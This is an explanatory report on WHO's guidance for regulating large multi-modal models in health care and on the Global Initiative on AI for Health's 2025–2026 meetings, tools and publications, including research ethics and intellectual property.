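WHO wants a regulator to assess and approve any large multi-modal model before it is deployed in health care. The regulator could be an existing agency for medical devices or medicines, or a new one. Developers and providers would have to prove that the product meets the requirements. They should also disclose information such as internal test results and how often the model's answers are made up. WHO wants ethical and human rights standards to apply whatever a product's risks or benefits.

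Large technology companies lobbied officials in the European Union to regulate only risky applications, not the general models behind them. They argued that oversight of the models would shift the whole burden to developers. WHO agrees that a developer should not answer for every use of its model, but thinks that providers and hospitals cannot take full responsibility for a model they did not build and may not understand. A developer that wants to stay out of health care can refuse to license its model for medical products, block medical questions or attach clear warnings. If it does none of these, WHO expects it to accept specific responsibilities.

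WHO repeats its 2021 recommendation that developers design AI for well-defined tasks, but this is poorly suited to LMMs, which WHO says differ from earlier AI partly because they can do things nobody trained them for. A regulator can test the hospital's chatbot on typical messages from patients, but it cannot test a general chatbot on every medical question someone might ask. WHO partly addresses this by recommending that governments identify products that fall between medicine and "wellness", set common standards for them and ban those that fail. This would be a lot of work for regulators in poorer countries, whom WHO describes as already overwhelmed by regulating medicines.

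#### Audits after release

After a model is approved, its answers can change over time, and people may use it in ways that neither the developer nor the provider expected. WHO therefore wants governments to require independent audits and impact assessments after release. An auditor of the hospital's chatbot might check whether its replies contain more errors in some languages than in others.

WHO also recommends audits during early development. It cites a proposal for three kinds, covering the company's management, the model and the products built on it. It adds that someone should check the quality of the audits, which seems wise given that researchers describe even auditing datasets as difficult, slow and expensive.

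#### Liability

WHO regards some harm from large multi-modal models as inevitable and wants compensation to be easier to obtain. If a hospital's chatbot wrongly tells a patient to ignore a symptom, the patient may be unable to show which company made the mistake or how it led to the injury. WHO suggests that governments introduce a "presumption of causality", under which a court would presume the causal link, leaving the patient with less to prove.

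Governments might also consider strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had not been careless. WHO acknowledges that this could discourage the use of more advanced models. Another possibility is a fund that compensates patients without deciding who was at fault. These proposals are more specific than the "faultless responsibility" in the 2021 guidance, but WHO leaves the choice to governments.

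### What WHO kept from 2021 and what it added

WHO kept all six principles and used them to judge generative AI. For example, WHO considers it inconsistent with transparency for a developer to conceal its training data. Using people's health data without meaningful consent violates their autonomy, and poor or biased data can conflict with safety and equity. WHO also repeats several older recommendations, such as involving patients and clinicians in design.

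The main addition is the division of duties among developers, providers and deployers. In 2021 WHO was mostly concerned with products made for health care. Many of the new recommendations are for companies whose models have a medical use only because someone else adapts them or a patient asks a medical question. WHO also pays much more attention to water use, open-source models, the workers who clean training data, and the risk that people will come to treat AI as the main authority on medical knowledge.

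Health ministries have little direct control over many of these matters. A ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot, but it usually cannot set the wages of data workers abroad or inspect a foreign company's training data. Public purchasing gives it some influence, and WHO suggests that governments and international agencies publish "target product profiles" describing the LMMs they want for health care. A large country could probably use these profiles to change what companies offer, but a small one would have to work with others.

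WHO promised to update the guidance as the technology developed. It still lists the text under the same title on its page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, and the January 2024 edition appears to be the current one.

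## 2025 to 2026: The Initiative builds tools while WHO issues further ethics guidance

The transition team had put the Initiative's new groups on hold in December 2023, but several were active by the Initiative's second meeting, held at the National University of Singapore from 17 to 19 March 2025. The meeting had 151 participants, 111 of them online, compared with nearly 400 in Riyadh, but it produced more definite plans, some with deadlines, according to ITU (2025).

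### What the working groups planned in Singapore

The data group built its plans on Croissant, a standard for describing datasets so that software can find and load them. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle already used it, and it covered more than a million datasets. The group wanted a version for health data by mid-2025, followed by a searchable index and a protocol for exchanging data and models with proof of origin and licence terms attached. Eventually it hoped to benchmark models across several health systems without moving the data from their original servers.

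The topic group on maternal and child health showed why this might be worthwhile. Alexandre Chiavegatto Filho of the University of São Paulo presented a model that predicts newborn deaths from five facts, such as birth weight and the mother's age. The 5% of babies it rated most at risk included more than 90% of those who died. Such models often do much worse in rural areas if developers train them on data from large cities. The group found that training on data from several countries worked better than training on data from one.

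The evaluation group planned a toolkit for health ministries and others who choose products. Its parts would cover whether a product is ready for use in a clinic, whether it achieves its purpose and whether it is worth the money. A country with little technical capacity could start with the essentials and add the rest later.

The regulatory group was using an analysis of more than 60 jurisdictions to draft a template law that countries could adapt. Prathiba Singh of the Delhi High Court presented a structure covering liability, privacy, technical standards and incentives for innovation. WHO had discussed this kind of model legislation in its 2021 guidance. Participants reported that doctors were often unsure whether and how to tell patients about AI, although WHO had published advice on this four years earlier. One proposal was to add AI to existing patients' bills of rights.

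The intellectual property group met for the first time. WIPO offered to draft guidance for policymakers and innovators, and the group agreed to choose three topics in May.

### The ethics report and the Open Code Initiative

Reis's update for the ethics group listed WHO's own work. The Expert Group had added documents on language models, gender and AI in the pharmaceutical industry. It was also preparing a casebook and working on chatbots, research governance and neurotechnology (devices that record or alter activity in the nervous system). WHO planned to publish guidance on chatbots and neurotechnology.

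The ethics text did reach the Initiative's engineers through the Open Code Initiative, which the data group presented. This is a set of open-source tools for collecting and labelling data, training and testing models, and preparing them for regulators. The meeting report describes the tools as "all framed around FG-AI4H DEL1", the Focus Group's edition of WHO's 2021 guidance.

Some features fit the guidance well. Audit trails can help establish who was responsible for a decision, and the tools support consent and privacy. But the meeting report doesn't explain how a developer would use them to check compliance with each of the six principles. A record of consent, for example, cannot show whether a patient felt free to refuse. The framing is evidence that WHO's text reached software developers through the Focus Group, but it is weaker evidence that the principles changed what the developers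 built.

### Hangzhou and the return of benchmarking

The third meeting took place in Hangzhou, China, from 16 to 18 September 2026, according to WHO's event page, *Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health* (2026). *Advancing AI for health* (2026), a December WHO press release reposted by WebWire, reports that more than 700 people from 41 countries took part. Three Chinese national institutions hosted the meeting, and participants visited hospitals and community health centres. A Chinese official reported that AI was helping general practitioners with diagnosis in more than 900 counties.

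The three agencies had invited descriptions of AI projects already in use and received 121, covering more than 80 countries. Six were presented as examples. The main lesson was that AI helps only if a health system can act on its results with prompt diagnosis, referral and treatment. Johan Lundin, whose topic group tests diagnostic AI in Kenya and Tanzania, had made much the same point at the Singapore meeting. The group's cervical screening software found 96–100% of cases, but Lundin listed treatment after diagnosis among the challenges.

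The groups set priorities for 2026–2027 in evaluation and regulation, data standards, intellectual property and local validation. Local validation includes a "benchmarking challenge" on how to test models with real patient data without sending sensitive information outside the institutions that hold it. This revives the Focus Group's original purpose in a different form. AIcrowd had tested the snakebite software on secret images that it held itself, whereas the priority in Hangzhou was to leave the data with the institutions, an arrangement the Focus Group had already described in DEL7.

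None of the listed priorities is specifically about ethics, and several plans from Singapore had moved to a later date:

| Plan in March 2025 | Original timing | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Template law | Draft by June 2025 | Absent from WHO's account of Hangzhou, which lists "implementation tools for regulators" as a priority |
| Evaluation toolkit | 2025 | Evaluation guidance is a priority for 2026–2027 |
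| Croissant for health data | Mid-2025 | Standards for describing and exchanging health data are a priority for 2026–2027 |
| Intellectual property guidance | Choice of topics in May 2025 | Published in July 2026 |
| WHO guidance on chatbots | No date | Apparently unpublished |
| WHO work on research governance | No date | Published in July 2026 |

The regulatory group had intended to present a package of documents at a symposium in South Korea in September 2025. It may have finished the template law without much publicity, or moved the law's contents into the tools for regulators. The Hangzhou release doesn't mention the template law, which is striking because it was the first commitment in the summary of the Singapore meeting report.

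The three publications at the top of WHO's *artificial intelligence* page in June 2026 included no new guidance on chatbots. The page dates the guidance on large multi-modal models to 25 March 2025, more than a year after its release, so WHO may have reissued it.

### WHO's report on research ethics

The work on research governance led to WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), which came out on 21 July. WHO (2026) announced it two months later, three days after the Hangzhou meeting ended. It covers studies that analyse health data with AI, studies that use AI tools for tasks such as finding participants, and tests of AI products for patients.

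Most countries require an independent ethics committee to review research on people before it starts. WHO argues that this system can miss AI research for several reasons. Some countries exempt studies of anonymised or public data, even though such studies can still produce biased or invented results. Committees may see a proposal before anyone understands the risks, and companies may not submit one at all. The tools are also easy to use, so people with no training in research ethics can run a study. Some may not realise they are doing research, for example when they adapt a language model for local use. A commercial product can follow within 12 months of the research, which leaves little time to correct mistakes.

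WHO warns that reviewing everything might overwhelm committees, so it suggests that others share the work, including funders, journals, regulators and data access committees, which decide who may use a dataset. WHO presents these suggestions as "considerations", as it did in its 2023 regulatory text, and calls them a starting point. It also pays particular attention to "ethics dumping", in which researchers use poorer countries for studies that would not be acceptable at home.

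The Initiative's benchmarking challenge tests diagnostic models on hospital records, which probably counts as research on an AI product under the definition in WHO's report. Keeping the records inside the hospital protects privacy, but it doesn't mean that patients agreed to this use of them, and WHO warns that existing consent procedures may not suit later AI research. The December press release does not mention ethics review for the challenge.

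### Language models: a technology or a health need

WHO's 2024 guidance covers all medical uses of one technology, large multi-modal models. In Singapore, the evaluation group instead agreed to start from needs such as triage, clinical decision support or remote monitoring, and to avoid categories such as "chatbot".

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, illustrates what each approach can reveal. An evaluator who starts from the need can compare a language model with a nurse on a telephone line or with older, rule-based software, using the same measure for all three, such as how many urgent cases they send to hospital in time. The evaluator might find that the nurse is better and cheaper, so this approach suits WHO's 2021 advice to ask whether to use AI at all. The approach also won't go out of date when a company releases a new kind of model.

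However, patients may also ask a triage chatbot about their medicines, and a test of triage would not cover those answers. It also would not show whether the developer had consent to use its training data or paid its data workers properly. WHO could address these matters in 2024 because it started with the technology and traced it back to the developer.

The evaluation group recognised that language models can answer the same question differently each time, which makes their results hard to validate. Kehan Wang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, later one of the hosts in Hangzhou, presented a way to reduce invented answers in public health. The software retrieves passages from WHO guidelines and bases its reply on them. Wang's team then measures accuracy with general tests of language models, such as TruthfulQA. A ministry would probably need both the evaluation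 group's toolkit, to choose a product, and the 2024 guidance, to decide what to demand from the company.

The larger difference is over approval. In 2024 WHO wanted a regulator to assess and approve every such model before its use in health care. The evaluation group does not certify products and aims only to give governments the means to evaluate them. The positions are compatible, since WHO had national regulators in mind, but a country without a capable regulator gets a toolkit and no decision on whether a product should be used. WHO has gone further in at least one other field. According to WIPO's *AI-enabled Health Innovation and IP* (2026), it recognised Qure.ai's software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays after an independent evaluation against WHO's performance standards. The evaluation group's narrower mandate is therefore a choice, though a sensible one for a group that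 was still looking for donors.

By the Hangzhou meeting, attention had moved to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Labrique called for human oversight in proportion to the risk. This seems more flexible than the 2021 principle that people should remain in full control of medical decisions, and WHO has not yet explained how to reconcile the two.

### Who owns the data and who gains from them

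WIPO's guide is the Initiative's clearest finished product from this period. The three agencies developed it together, and ITU gives the release date as 9 July 2026, during the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The guide explains what a company might patent, keep secret, license or publish at each stage from the first idea for a product to its worldwide sale.

Patents suit technical methods, but the applicant must disclose the invention, and protection usually ends after 20 years. A trade secret lasts as long as the owner can keep it, so the guide recommends secrecy for assets such as datasets and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Copyright covers software code and manuals. The guide's case studies describe eight companies, each of which combined several kinds of protection.

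WHO's 2021 recommendations on benefit-sharing, by contrast, started with what patients and health systems should gain. The guide does include ways to widen access, such as charging poorer countries less, letting a local manufacturer use the technology, or licensing it separately for different diseases or regions. But these are optional for the owner and mostly concern the price and use of the finished product. The people whose records helped train it have no claim to a share of the profits.

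Qure.ai, an Indian company, illustrates the difference. Its tools serve about 15 million patients a year in more than 90 countries, many of them in places with few radiologists. WIPO says the company's most valuable confidential assets probably include scans from populations that Western datasets underrepresent. Such a collection gives an innovator an advantage to protect, but under the 2021 guidance a health ministry would also want to know what the hospitals and patients who supplied the scans received in return. A good, affordable screening service might be a fair exchange, but somebody has to negotiate it.

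On benefit-sharing, the texts mostly address different questions, and a company could follow both. Their advice on disclosure conflicts, even though WHO wrote the guidance and helped to develop the guide. The guide lists negative results, records of failed experiments and "model limitations" among the things a company may protect as trade secrets. WHO's 2021 guidance asks developers to publish a product's limits before they deploy it, and in 2024 WHO objected to developers concealing their training data. The guide acknowledges that regulators may require documentation and explanations, and suggests that companies could commit to sharing results for different population groups. But a company could follow the guide and still disclose a weakness only to a regulator, not to doctors and patients.

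WIPO's influence doesn't fully explain this. At a 2025 workshop, the three agencies identified support for "local ownership and privacy" in data governance as an area for further work, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. That July, they also released a brief on AI in traditional medicine, which Nutrition Insight's *AI for Good Global Summit* describes as a roadmap for protecting cultural heritage and data sovereignty (a community's control over its own data).

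WHO returned to the subject at an event alongside a WIPO meeting on 22 September 2026. Margo Bagley of Emory University said that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs based on traditional knowledge, but make it harder to trace whose knowledge was used. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group on intellectual property, proposed benefit-sharing and a way to govern data without collecting them all in one place, according to WHO (2026). In this field, communities seem to get more attention as owners than patients do in the guide to innovators.

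### One programme or two

Muralidharan and colleagues present all this work as one programme. They give the Initiative four priorities (ethics, regulation, implementation and operations) and place WHO's 2021 and 2024 guidance under ethics. They also describe WHO's online ethics course as one of the Initiative's practical tools. They argue that because countries differ in their values, each has to decide what ethical AI means in its own setting. In their view, the Initiative can help each country turn general guidance into regulation and then into working services.

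A health ministry might plausibly use the material this way. The agencies describe their roles in similar terms, and WIPO says WHO's contribution to the Initiative is based partly on the 2021 guidance. The course may be the best example of the connection, since it puts WHO's principles in a form people can use in their work.

It is less convincing as an account of who produced the guidance. WHO published the 2021 text two years before the Initiative existed. Ten of the article's 18 authors worked at WHO and none at ITU or WIPO. The article's abstract names only WHO as the Initiative's founder. WHO says the Expert Group has guided its publications on AI ethics since 2019.

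The 2026 research ethics report followed the same pattern. Malpani was again the lead writer, and WHO drew on the Expert Group, other outside specialists and its own research ethics committee. The Expert Group still had 21 members and the same co-chairs, though its membership had changed. None of the outside members, observers or reviewers named in the report is on the participant list for Singapore, but seven WHO staff members are named in both. Neither the acknowledgements nor the introduction mentions the Initiative. WHO also issued a discussion paper on AI and health policymaking in June and announced it under its own name (WHO, 2026).

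The guide on intellectual property, by contrast, began with the Initiative's working group, which identified the need for it. The three agencies wrote it together. It refers readers to WHO's 2021 guidance for background, but the Expert Group had no announced role in the guide. The two streams therefore appear to share staff and an audience but to choose and approve their texts separately.

### Money and uptake

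Little is public about the Initiative's finances, and neither the Singapore report nor the Hangzhou press release gives a budget. In Singapore, the data group was relying on volunteers and contributions in kind, and said it would need more money to expand. The evaluation group named the Wellcome Trust, the Botnar Foundation and WHO as supporters of its toolkit, without giving amounts, and planned to look for other donors. Most outside experts had to pay their own way, and WHO was seeking funds to bring in people who could not. Experts who can afford to volunteer may not know what rural clinics need in the poorer countries the programme is aimed at.

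The ethics course has the best figures on reach. Muralidharan and colleagues report more than 25,000 users in 178 countries, and by March 2025 Reis put the number of learners at nearly 30,000. These figures show wide interest, but not whether anyone changed a law, a purchasing decision or a treatment because of the course.

There is even less evidence about the Initiative's tools. Participants in Singapore suggested counting the countries that adopt the evaluation framework, which would be a good measure, but the Hangzhou release has no such count. The 121 projects were already in use, and the release does not attribute them to the Initiative's tools. In Hangzhou, officials from ten countries, including Brazil, Ghana and Zambia, said their needs included reliable infrastructure, trained staff, lasting finance and locally validated AI. The Initiative can help with validation, but most of the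 rest depends on national budgets. Adoption may also be slow even where governments are willing. A participant in Singapore with experience in Malaysia said it takes years of advocacy to get international guidelines into a national system.
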